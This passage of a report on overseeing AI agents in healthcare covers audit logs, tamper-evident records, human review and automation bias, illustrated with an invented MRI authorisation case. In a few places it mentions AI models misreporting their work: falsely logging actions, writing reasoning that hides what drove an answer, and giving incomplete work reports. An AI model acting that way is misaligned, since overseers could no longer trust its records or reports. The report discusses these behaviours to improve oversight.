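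The update won't take effect soon, if at all. HHS has moved the target date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The law firm suspects that HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that the proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, and that more than 100 health systems and other provider organisations asked HHS to withdraw it because of its cost and deadlines. The current rule stays in effect meanwhile, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*.

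### Why ordinary access logs fall short

An EHR's access log records which account opened which chart. If an agent uses an employee's login, its activity is recorded under the employee's name. A privacy officer who sees that her account opened 400 charts in an hour may suspect her of snooping, even though the agent opened them to prepare requests while she was at lunch.

The problem can also arise with an approved connection. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* confirms that ChatGPT reaches Epic through each user's own account. If a log records only the account, a chart that ChatGPT read looks the same as one the doctor read. Before staff start using the connection, a hospital should check that its EHR also records the application's OAuth client identifier.

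When an agent works on screen, several organisations' logs each record part of what it does. The clinic's EHR records that an account opened a chart at 9:03, and the payer's portal records that an account submitted a form at 10:16. Neither log shows what happened in between, such as which document the agent took the diagnosis from. The two systems' clocks may also differ, which is why IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)*, a guide to recording health data events, recommends a consistent time base such as UTC.

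The deployer can fill the gap with a log from the software that runs the agent. That software handles every action and screenshot, as OpenAI's *Computer use* describes, so it can save both. The log needs both because a reviewer can learn little from a click's position without seeing which button was there.

Someone still has to connect these logs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving every entry one identifier for the whole job and another for the task that triggered the entry, so that a reviewer can follow work from one agent to the next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping trails coherent across organisations. That works inside the clinic, but nobody coordinates the clinic's agent with the payer's. The payer's reference number may be the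 only link between their logs, so the clinic's agent should save it.

### AuditEvent and Provenance in FHIR

FHIR has two resources for audit trails. An AuditEvent records an event, such as an agent opening a chart. A Provenance resource records how a piece of information reached its current state, for example who wrote an order and what they based it on.

FHIR calls every participant in an event an "agent", whether it is a person, an organisation or a device. According to HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, an entry can name several participants, so the entry for submitting the MRI form could list the employee as a practitioner and the AI agent as a device. Only one participant may be the requestor, the one who started the activity. If a doctor asks ChatGPT to read a chart, the doctor is the requestor. If an AI agent prepares requests overnight, the clinic has to decide whether the requestor is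 the AI agent or the person who set up the job.

An AuditEvent can also record the policy that authorised each participant, the purpose of the access, the order that led to the work, and the exact version of each document, but all of these fields are optional. A valid entry needs only the type of event, the time of recording, one participant and the source of the report, so an entry that names the employee but omits the agent still meets the standard. A hospital that wants both names has to require them in its contract with the vendor.

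HL7 expects every application involved in an event to write its own AuditEvent, so duplicates are normal, and comparing them can reveal errors. If the clinic's server recorded that a chart was opened and the agent's software did not, one of the two logs is incomplete or wrong. The published version of AuditEvent is still for trial use, but *AuditEvent Definitions*, HL7's working draft of the next release, labels it "normative", HL7's term for stable content.

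AuditEvents are meant mainly for security and privacy staff, whereas a Provenance resource can stay with the record it describes. For the MRI order, it could list the agent as the draft's author, the doctor as the signer, and the notes the agent used. That would help doctors trace errors that spread through charts, like the mistaken diagnosis of pulmonary embolism that three doctors copied from one hospital summary. The cardiologist could see that software wrote the diagnosis and which note it came from. But the link would break as soon as someone pasted the sentence into a new note as plain text.

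### A log for the MRI request

The log below is invented and follows the request for the woman with the locked knee. All eight entries share one job number, and the agent's entries also record its release number, its model version and the clinic as its principal. M23.91 is the diagnosis code for an unspecified internal derangement of the right knee, a broad term for damage inside the joint. M23.92 is the equivalent code for the left knee.

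| Entry | Time | Who acted | Action and data | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | Agent, at the doctor's request | Read the patient's message | Doctor's sign-in and read scope | Opened |
| 2 | 09:03 | Agent, at the doctor's request | Read visit note (version 2), X-ray report (version 1) and physiotherapy letter (version 1) | Patient-level scope | All three opened |
| 3 | 09:05 | Agent, at the doctor's request | Drafted the reply and the order, with code M23.91 | Tool that saves only drafts | Saved unsigned |
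| 4 | 09:31 | Doctor | Signed the order, with code M23.91, and sent the reply | Doctor's signing rights | Both took effect |
| 5 | 09:34 | Agent | Filled in the payer's form (version 1), with code M23.92 | Agent's portal account; form instructions (version 13) | Saved as a draft |
| 6 | 10:15 | Employee | Approved the form (version 1) | Clinic's approval rule | Approved |
| 7 | 10:16 | Agent | Submitted the form (version 1) | Approval in entry 6 | Payer's reference number saved |
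| 8 | 11:20 the next day | Payer | Refused the request because the diagnosis was for the other knee | Payer's criteria | Refusal notice saved |

### Tracing the wrong code

The reviewer works backwards from the refusal. The agent submitted the same version of the form that the employee approved, so nobody changed the code after the approval. The doctor's signed order has the correct code. The wrong code first appears in entry 5, which records the agent filling in the form.

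The wrong code, M23.92, came from the physiotherapy letter, not from a typing error by the agent. The clinic saved the text of every document the agent opened, and the code appears only in that letter. A receptionist at the physiotherapy practice had chosen the wrong knee. The clinic also saved version 13 of the agent's instructions, which were to take the diagnosis from the latest treatment record. That record was the letter, so the agent had followed the clinic's instructions.

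The clinic can now change the instruction so that the agent takes the code from the signed order, and ask the physiotherapy practice to correct its letter. It can also check every other form that the agent filled in under version 13 against the code on the corresponding order. If the agent had filled in 600 forms and nine didn't match, staff could correct those nine before more patients received refusals. The log also shows that the employee approved a form that didn't match the order, but it can't show whether she compared the two.

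### Reconstructing a decision as it stood

Suppose the physiotherapy practice had already corrected its letter by the time of the review. Every document in the chart would then have the right code, and the reviewer would probably conclude that the agent had made up the wrong one. Point-in-time reconstruction avoids this mistake by recreating the facts and rules as they stood when a person or software made the decision.

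Knight writes in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* that when someone challenges an old decision, most health plans can show that a person looked at it, but far fewer can show the data and rules that applied at the time. Her article was written for CureIS Healthcare, a vendor to health plans, and gives no figures, but the problem is easy to recognise in any system that overwrites old information. It also affects compliance with laws such as Arizona's, because a payer will struggle to show that its medical director reviewed a refusal independently if it has no record of what the director saw.

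For the MRI request, the clinic would need to keep four things:

- **The chart:** the version of each document that the agent opened, including any that someone later corrected.
- **The payer's criteria:** the text that applied that day, since a payer that asked for six weeks of physiotherapy in March may ask for twelve in June.
- **The agent's instructions:** the full prompt, including any text that the software added from a handbook or an earlier session.
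- **The model and its tools:** the exact model version, its settings, and the functions and permissions it had.

FHIR can point to versions of documents, but it has no dedicated place for a prompt. *Operational Identity* (2026) describes PROV-AGENT, which extends a general web standard for provenance to cover an agent's prompts, responses and decisions. In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) propose that deployers also keep every version of the rules that allow or block an agent's actions, so that an auditor can check those rules. All three work at IBM, and their proposed framework has no results from a hospital.

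Even if the clinic keeps these things, it may not be able to repeat the decision. A clinic that uses a developer's model over the internet has no copy of it, so it can't rerun a case after the developer retires that version. The same model can also give different answers to the same request, as the repeated attempts in CHI-Bench showed. The clinic therefore has to save what the agent wrote and did, because a rerun can only suggest what it might have done.

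### Protecting the log

A log is weak evidence if someone can change it without leaving a trace. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can edit an entry undetected. At the next, the system only lets users add entries, not delete or reorder them. The third uses hashes, which are short codes computed from data that change if the data changes. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone alters entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 6. At the highest level, the system adds digital signatures, which let an outsider check the log without trusting the organisation that kept it.

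An administrator who controls the whole log could change entry 5 and recompute every hash after it, so a chain of hashes alone would not reveal the change. The clinic can detect this by sending the latest hash to an outside party each day, since the rewritten chain would no longer match the hash that was sent.

These methods can't show that an entry was true when it was written. If the model writes its own log and falsely records that it attached the physiotherapy notes, a digital signature only proves that nobody has changed the entry since it was signed. The software around the model should therefore write the entries, using the responses it gets from the EHR and the portal. Nian and colleagues found that few existing systems are close to this standard, and that only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

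HIPAA's audit-control standard doesn't set a period for keeping logs, and the proposed update would leave the period to each organisation's policy. HIPAA does require organisations to keep their security policies and certain other documentation for six years, which many could reasonably use as a guide. A clinic also has to consider how long a payer can reopen a claim and how long a patient has to sue, since either side may want the log in court.

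Keeping logs for a long time puts patients' privacy at risk, because a log detailed enough to explain an agent's actions contains much of their medical information. If an agent handles 25 requests a day and the software saves 60 screenshots for each, the clinic collects 1,500 images a day, or 375,000 in a year of 250 working days. Many will show names, addresses and diagnoses that have nothing to do with the request. Anyone who steals the log gets this chart information without having to get past the EHR's protections.

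HHS advises organisations to strictly limit access to audit trails. A clinic can also reduce what the log contains by storing a reference to version 1 of the physiotherapy letter, along with its hash, instead of a copy. The reviewer can then open the letter in the EHR and use the hash to check that the text is the same. This works only if the EHR keeps old versions. For screen-based work, the clinic could delete most screenshots after a few months and keep those taken just before a commit action. This could delete the only image that shows where a wrong code came from, so the clinic should keep all the screenshots for any request that a payer refuses or a patient disputes.

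### Whether an agent's reasoning is evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that text may not accurately explain their actions. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers log this reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Khan and colleagues would also record an agent's goals, plans and confidence, but they list "false legibility" among the risks of healthcare agents, where an agent gives an overly simple justification that misleads both clinician and patient.

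*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a test of how complete models' written reasoning is. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. The results show that a model can give plausible reasoning that leaves out what changed its answer, but the percentages don't apply to the healthcare agents of late 2026, because the models are old and the questions artificial.

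The 2026 findings on GPT-6.2 Astra's incomplete work reports and ChatGPT Health's unreliable confidence are also reasons for caution, although neither is about the reasoning text.

Records of inputs and actions support narrower but more reliable conclusions. In the MRI case, they show that the agent opened the physiotherapy letter before it filled in the form, that M23.92 appeared in no other document it had read, and that it typed that code. If the agent had written in its reasoning that it took the diagnosis from the signed order, the reviewer could see that the order contained a different code. If the records showed that the agent had never opened the letter, the reviewer could rule out the letter as the source, whatever explanation the agent gave.

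These records still don't prove that the letter caused the error, since the agent could have mistyped the last digit of the correct code. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) suggests testing this kind of question by removing results from a patient's chart to see which ones the agent was relying on. The clinic could similarly run the case 20 times with the letter and 20 times without it. If the agent typed M23.92 in 18 of the runs with the letter and none of the runs without it, the letter would almost certainly be the source.

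The same paper describes Decision2Care, an agent that can choose only from a fixed set of options. At each stage, it records the available evidence and the probability it gave each option. A reviewer can use this record to go through a missed diagnosis step by step. The researchers evaluated it on past cases, so they don't yet know how clinicians would use the record or whether it would change their decisions.

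Removing documents can also give a false result when the chart contains the same information more than once. If the physiotherapy practice had sent two letters with the same wrong code, the agent could still find the code after the clinic removed one, and the reviewer might wrongly conclude that the removed letter had made no difference.

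## When human review works and when it fails

In the invented MRI case, an employee approved a form that named the wrong knee, and the clinic couldn't tell from its log whether she had compared the form with the doctor's order. The clinic relied on her approval as the last check before the form reached the payer. The number of errors such a check stops depends on which actions the reviewer sees, how long she has for each, and whether she can see the evidence itself or only the agent's version of it.

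### Four kinds of review

Approval before action means that nothing takes effect until a person accepts it. A careful reviewer can stop any kind of error, including one that nobody predicted, before it reaches a patient or payer. But each action takes up a person's time and is delayed whenever that person is busy or off duty. Approval before action suits acts that are dangerous to get wrong or hard to undo, such as ordering a blood thinner or cancelling an operation.

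Reviewing can also use up the time the agent was supposed to save. Researchers at Dartmouth built a tool that compares AI-drafted replies to patients with those written by health professionals, and analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. They concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026).

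Under exception review, a person sees only the cases that the agent or a rule flags. This takes far less staff time than reviewing every case, and it catches detectable problems such as a missing document or a dose above a limit. No one reviews an error that looks ordinary, because it isn't flagged. Exception review suits frequent actions with criteria that software can test.

In random sampling, a person checks actions picked by chance. A small sample catches few errors, but it shows roughly how many there are, including kinds that no rule flags. Sampling is enough by itself only for actions that do little harm and that staff can easily reverse, such as sending appointment reminders.

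Review after the fact checks actions that have already taken effect, as in the second phase of Utah's Doctronic pilot. It can't prevent the first harm, but a physician who finds a wrong renewal the next morning can still keep the patient from taking most of a 90-day supply. The reviewer may also have information that wasn't available beforehand, such as a payer's refusal or a patient's complaint. This kind of review suits actions whose harm builds slowly enough for someone to step in.

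A deployer can combine these methods. The clinic could hold every flagged form for approval and check a random sample of the others the next day.

### A thousand actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 3 percent of them, or 30, are wrong. Checking every action at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, which is more than four people can do in an eight-hour day. If the reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, they stop 18 and let 12 through. Checking a random 10 percent sample takes a tenth of the time, but the sample contains only about three errors, and the reviewers catch about two of them.

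Exception review takes as much work as that sample if the software flags 100 actions. The number of errors it catches depends on how well the software chooses which actions to flag. In the table, the flagged actions include 24 of the 30 errors when the flagging is good and six when it is bad.

| What people review | Hours a day | Errors they see | Errors they catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
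| All 1,000 actions | 33.3 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Random 100 | 3.3 | 3 | about 2 | about 28 |
| 100 flagged well | 3.3 | 24 | about 14 | about 16 |
| 100 flagged badly | 3.3 | 6 | about 4 | about 26 |
| 100 flagged well, 10 minutes each, 90% spotted | 16.7 | 24 | about 22 | about 8 |

When flags are good, reviewers who check only the flagged cases catch four fifths as many errors as they would by checking everything, in a tenth of the time. If a clinic spends some of the saved hours on the flagged cases, and this raises detection to 90 percent, it catches more errors than full review would, in half the time.

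Flags are likely to be unreliable when they depend on the agent's own uncertainty. The agent that copied the left-knee code from a physiotherapy letter had followed its instructions and had no reason to flag anything. A simple rule comparing the form's code with the code on the signed order would have caught the error.

Sampling helps the clinic find out whether its flags are good or bad. Good flags leave six errors among the 900 unflagged actions, and bad ones leave 24. Reviewers who check 100 unflagged actions a day for ten days will find about four errors if the flags are good and about 16 if they are bad. Those ten days of sampling take as much reviewer time as one day of full review.

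A random sample gives a misleading error rate unless the clinic also knows what share of errors its reviewers miss. Over 20 days, a 10 percent sample would include 2,000 actions and about 60 errors. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of errors would find about 36 and report an error rate of 1.8 percent instead of 3 percent.

Two minutes is a reasonable estimate for a human check, but it may be too long for some tasks. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* reports that each additional patient message takes just over two minutes of EHR time, including writing the reply, looking things up and placing orders. If a doctor spent two minutes checking an agent's draft reply, the draft would save almost no time.

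### Doctors and drafts with planted errors

The 60 percent detection rate may be an overestimate. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area caught errors in AI drafts. Each physician used the drafts to answer 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75 percent agreed that they were safe to use.

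Reviewers with that record would miss 20 of the 30 daily errors in the example after the same 33 hours of work. The simulation was small, and the physicians were not treating real patients. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so a physician who became suspicious after finding one faulty draft had many chances to find another.

Training doesn't remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint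 of the trial, reports average scores of 84.9 percent for the group given sound recommendations and 73.3 percent for the group given some with errors, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Because the second group's average includes three cases with sound recommendations, the loss on the other three was probably close to twice as large.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers grounds to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to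 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. These results show how far readers will follow advice they believe in, but they don't measure how often this happens in hospitals, since a product that was wrong 30 percent of the time would be hard to sell.

The best counter-evidence comes from a randomised trial in pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compares pathologists' diagnoses with and without an AI model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting its error. If all 12 were among those 120, the model's errors misled pathologists about one time in ten. Overall, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 2.5 times as high with the model's help.

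Direct access to the evidence can't fully explain why the pathologists missed fewer errors. They examined the tissue themselves instead of reading someone's account of it, but the radiologists also had the mammograms in front of them. Researchers planted the errors in the other experiments, while the pathology model made its own, which may have been easier to recognise. Miss rates run from about a tenth to well over half, so a hospital can't take its reviewers' detection rate from somebody else's study.

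### Effort, explanations and warnings

In a randomised experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra effort or when they already viewed AI favourably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that people defer more to AI as its answers get harder to check independently.

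Many approval screens make it harder to dispute an agent's form than to accept it. A reviewer can accept the form with one click, but to dispute it they have to open the chart, find the order and retype the field.

The same review found that showing the AI's reasons, a popular remedy, doesn't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes makes people trust wrong answers more. A convincing reason for choosing M23.92 could well have reassured the employee.

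Warnings from a separate source look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on the average rating from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

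The design can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the general accuracy figure. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than natural ones, since models trained on similar text can share a misconception. Even so, the result supports the arithmetic above, in which a good flag helps more than many extra hours of unguided checking.

### Cigna's bulk denials

A well-known failure of human review involved a system much simpler than an AI agent. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a list that the insurer Cigna had created more than a decade earlier to match procedures with acceptable diagnoses. When a claim didn't match, the software marked it for denial and a company doctor gave the sign-off that many states require.

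Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and described doing 50 at a time. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many such cases each had cleared.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed his deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the blood was drawn, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. Few patients go that far, and Cigna had estimated that only 5 percent would appeal a PXDX denial.

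Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system sped up payment for claims with the correct codes and denied nobody care, because the reviews took place after treatment. It also disputed that its doctors refused claims without examining them. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides in a patients' lawsuit, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial.

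A doctor who only checks whether a code appears on a list may need very little time, but she repeats the software's comparison without adding any medical judgment. A fact in van Terheyden's medical record decided his case, but former employees said the doctors never opened that record.

The lawsuit is still pending in a federal court in California. In March 2025 the judge dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits but let part of the case proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. The patients still allege that Cigna breached its duty under ERISA to act in members' interests and broke California's unfair competition law. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, the parties proposed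 to finish their arguments about whether the case can cover all affected members in March 2027. An earlier court order set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

Faster software makes the same practice easier to repeat. Knight describes claims queues in which an AI system produces thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers study the hardest ones, skim the rest and approve the batch. Her vendor-written account doesn't show how common such queues are.

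### The argument in *The Lancet*

In June 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* that keeping a human in the loop is more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection, partly because clinicians lack the time to question the software's output. They add that in many poorer countries, each clinician has so many patients that relying on someone always being free to check the software is unrealistic and may even add risk.

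The viewpoint's other reasons apply even to a reviewer with plenty of time. AI can repeat an existing inequality on a scale no individual doctor could. The rules treat a single reviewer as neutral, but that reviewer is badly placed to detect harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. For example, a payer's software might ask for extra documents slightly more often when the patient is an older woman who speaks little English. Each request would look reasonable to the nurse who approves it, and the pattern would appear only when somebody compared thousands of cases. The viewpoint proposes that AI be one input among several in a clinical discussion, that communities have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and that liability move from clinicians to institutions.

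*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) shows that rejecting an AI's output often brings the reviewer more work and risk than accepting it. A specialist examines a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, reassure the patient, and take the blame if the tool was right. Requiring her to review the output does little if overriding it is so much harder for her than accepting it.

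Some critics would reduce the clinician's role. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II argues that oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians to check each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies in which AI alone did better on complex medical reasoning than people using the same AI. In such cases, reviewers can add more errors than they remove. In the example, 970 of the 1,000 daily actions are correct. If reviewers wrongly changed 2 percent of those, they would add about 19 errors while removing 18.

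### The case for keeping a reviewer

Most of the experiments compare doctors who received bad advice with doctors who received good advice or none, so they don't show how an agent with a human reviewer compares with one that acts alone. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, the physicians fixed only a third of the faulty drafts, but without their review every faulty draft would have gone to a patient.

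Studies in which AI beats AI-assisted doctors are weak evidence that an agent can work unsupervised. They test reasoning on prepared cases rather than administrative work, where the best agents failed about half the tasks or more in the independent tests of 2026. High diagnostic scores are therefore a poor reason for a clinic to remove its reviewers.

Danielle Bitterman, a physician who studies language models, told TechTarget that a human in the loop is "an essential safety step" but not a complete solution. She also wants clinicians trained to supervise the models, and systems to monitor the models' quality. That seems the right balance, but review protects patients only if clinics don't use it as an excuse to install a worse agent. If a clinic accepts an agent that gets 8 percent of its 1,000 daily actions wrong because "a human checks everything", and reviewers catch 60 percent of the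 errors, 32 will get through each day. That is more than the 30 that an agent with a 3 percent error rate would make without review.

### What makes a review effective

In a 2026 commentary that Duke Health summarises, Davy van de Sande and colleagues say meaningful oversight requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. The experiments suggest that oversight also needs independent evidence and a measured detection rate.

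Time is the easiest condition to check, because the software already records when a reviewer opens a case and when she approves it. Cigna used such records to track speed. A clinic could instead use them to investigate when approvals that should take two minutes start taking five seconds. A manager who sets a daily quota also limits how long each review can last, regardless of the written policy.

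Reviewers need to see evidence other than the agent's output. For the MRI request, the approval screen could show the signed order beside the form and highlight the two codes that differ. An employee who sees only the finished form can judge whether it looks complete, but not whether it lists the correct knee.

An independent reviewer forms a view before the agent's answer can influence it. The employee could read the doctor's order and select the knee before seeing the agent's form. This takes a few extra seconds, so a clinic might do it only for the fields where an error would do the most harm. Reviewers are also less independent if their bonus depends on throughput or their employer gains from refusals, because they then have a reason to agree with the software.

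Reviewers need the authority to reject a form without justifying it at greater length than an approval. If a reviewer rejects a form, the agent should stop, and no supervisor should release the form merely to clear the queue. A health system could count rejections as well as approvals. If nobody in a department has rejected anything for three months, the agent may be excellent, but the reviewers may also have stopped checking the forms carefully.

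A clinic can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Each month it alters some forms, puts them in the queue with the real ones, blocks them from being sent, and counts how many the reviewers catch. A reliable estimate requires enough planted errors. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent, while catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50 to 70 percent. The planted errors should also resemble the agent's real ones, such as the skipped final steps that were common in CHI-Bench.

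Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that a person who mostly approves software's work may become less able to check it, and argues that hospitals must maintain pathologists' expertise even when AI handles more of the work. An authorization clerk who never fills in a form herself will forget what payers usually ask for. To keep reviewers in practice, the clinic can give each of them some cases to do from scratch, and then compare the results with the agent's.

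### Using AI reviewers first

If people can't check everything, software could do the first round of checks. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system modelled on a hospital, where a nurse handles simple cases and passes difficult ones to a physician or specialist. One program picks the kinds of expertise a case needs, and another assigns AI agents with those roles to three tiers. Each agent rates the risk from low to critical and its own confidence from 0 to 1, explains its reasoning, and says whether the case should go higher. One agent's request is enough to escalate a case, although the tier above can send it back. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides.

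The system can also refer cases to a human reviewer. It often did so even when its agents reported high confidence, because they had rated the risk as high or critical. This is a better rule than referring only cases where an agent reports low confidence.

Kim and colleagues report that their system beat the alternatives on four of five safety benchmarks. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62.0 percent on medical triage, against 57.1 percent for the next best method. Removing the lowest tier reduced safety the most, and putting stronger models there improved it. This makes sense, since the higher tiers can't correct a case that the lowest tier never sends them. In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40 to 60 percent.

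A system that gets more than a third of triage cases wrong is not ready to replace human reviewers. The benchmarks also score answers rather than actions in a health record, and the models date from 2025. When Kim and colleagues compare their design with other methods, they rate the risk of failure under human oversight as "very low", a rating that is hard to reconcile with the experiments on automation bias.

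AI reviewers add most when they make different mistakes from both the agent and the people. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 60 percent of the 30 daily errors and a person then catches 60 percent of the rest. Together they stop about 25. If the AI reviewer misses exactly the errors that the person would miss, they stop 18, no more than the person alone. A clinic that runs its agent and its AI reviewer on the same model is more likely to get the second result. A person who knows that software has already checked a form may also look less carefully, which is a new form of automation bias.

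### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European Union law makes some of these conditions compulsory. Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include much diagnostic software. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with safeguards that match the systems' risks, their autonomy and the setting in which they are used. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

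Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. For low-risk steps, a hospital could probably review only exceptions if it could show that this kept the risks under control. The article sets no minimum review time or detection rate. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard by itself, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial showed the bias even though they had just taken a course on evaluating AI output.

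These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, including emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for healthcare services. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. An agent that only copies facts from a chart onto a form may fall outside both groups, even though a mistake on that form can delay a patient's scan.

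## Monitoring agents, stopping them and correcting their errors

Rejecting a bad form deals with only that form. Someone at the clinic also has to know which agents are running, notice when one gets worse, shut it off, and correct the errors it has already made in other organisations' systems.

### A register of agents

Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, warn of "agent sprawl". Departments and vendors keep adding agents until several do the same job, nobody is sure who owns them, and they still have their permissions after their work has ended. A clinic might buy an authorization agent for MRI requests, and its EHR vendor might later switch on another. Both would then read the same order and send the payer a request. The manager who set up the first agent may have left by then, but the agent's portal account would still work.

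The proposed remedy starts with a single register that lists every agent's purpose, permissions, accountable owner and expiry date. For the MRI agent, the clinic could also list a deputy owner, the current model and instructions, and a telephone number for payers that notice something odd. OpenAI reported its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal to an inbox for tips from the public, so a known contact is worth having.

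*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, suggests listing every tool that routes, submits, updates or schedules anything without approval for each action. The EHR's list of registered applications shows what access many of these tools have. It won't show agents that sign in as employees, so the clinic has to ask its departments about them.

Prakash and colleagues add four layers to the register: coordination between agents, limits on patient information, checks on each action with an emergency stop, and a process for retiring agents. They have tested this framework only in a simulation of three invented hospitals. Over six simulated months, it cut incidents by 56 to 63 percent compared with no governance. But the researchers chose how often things went wrong. They also assumed that their framework would detect 78 to 92 percent of problems and a generic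 one 25 to 50 percent, so the result largely follows from their assumptions.

The less favorable results may be more useful to a hospital. Only about a fifth of the simulated hospitals that used the full framework reached the second of its four maturity levels within six months. When adoption stalled partway, about 80 percent of the benefit disappeared.

### Widening an agent's authority in stages

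An agent can start with no power to act and gain it as evidence accumulates. In a silent trial, it works on real requests but nobody uses the results. It then writes drafts that an employee submits herself. Next, it submits each form after she approves it, and finally it submits some forms alone, up to a daily limit. The thresholds below are invented and show how the clinic might do this for MRI requests.

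| Stage | Evidence needed to move up | What moves the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | 500 forms compared with the ones staff submitted: none for the wrong patient or knee, 95% complete | Not applicable |
| Drafts only | 500 drafts: staff correct a fact in fewer than 3% and catch most planted errors | Another patient's details in a draft |
| Approval before action | 1,000 submissions: the portal shows the right form and attachments for 99% | Corrections to more than 5% of forms in a week |
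| Limited independent action | No higher stage; staff check a 10% sample | A form for the wrong patient or knee, a new model, or a redesigned portal |

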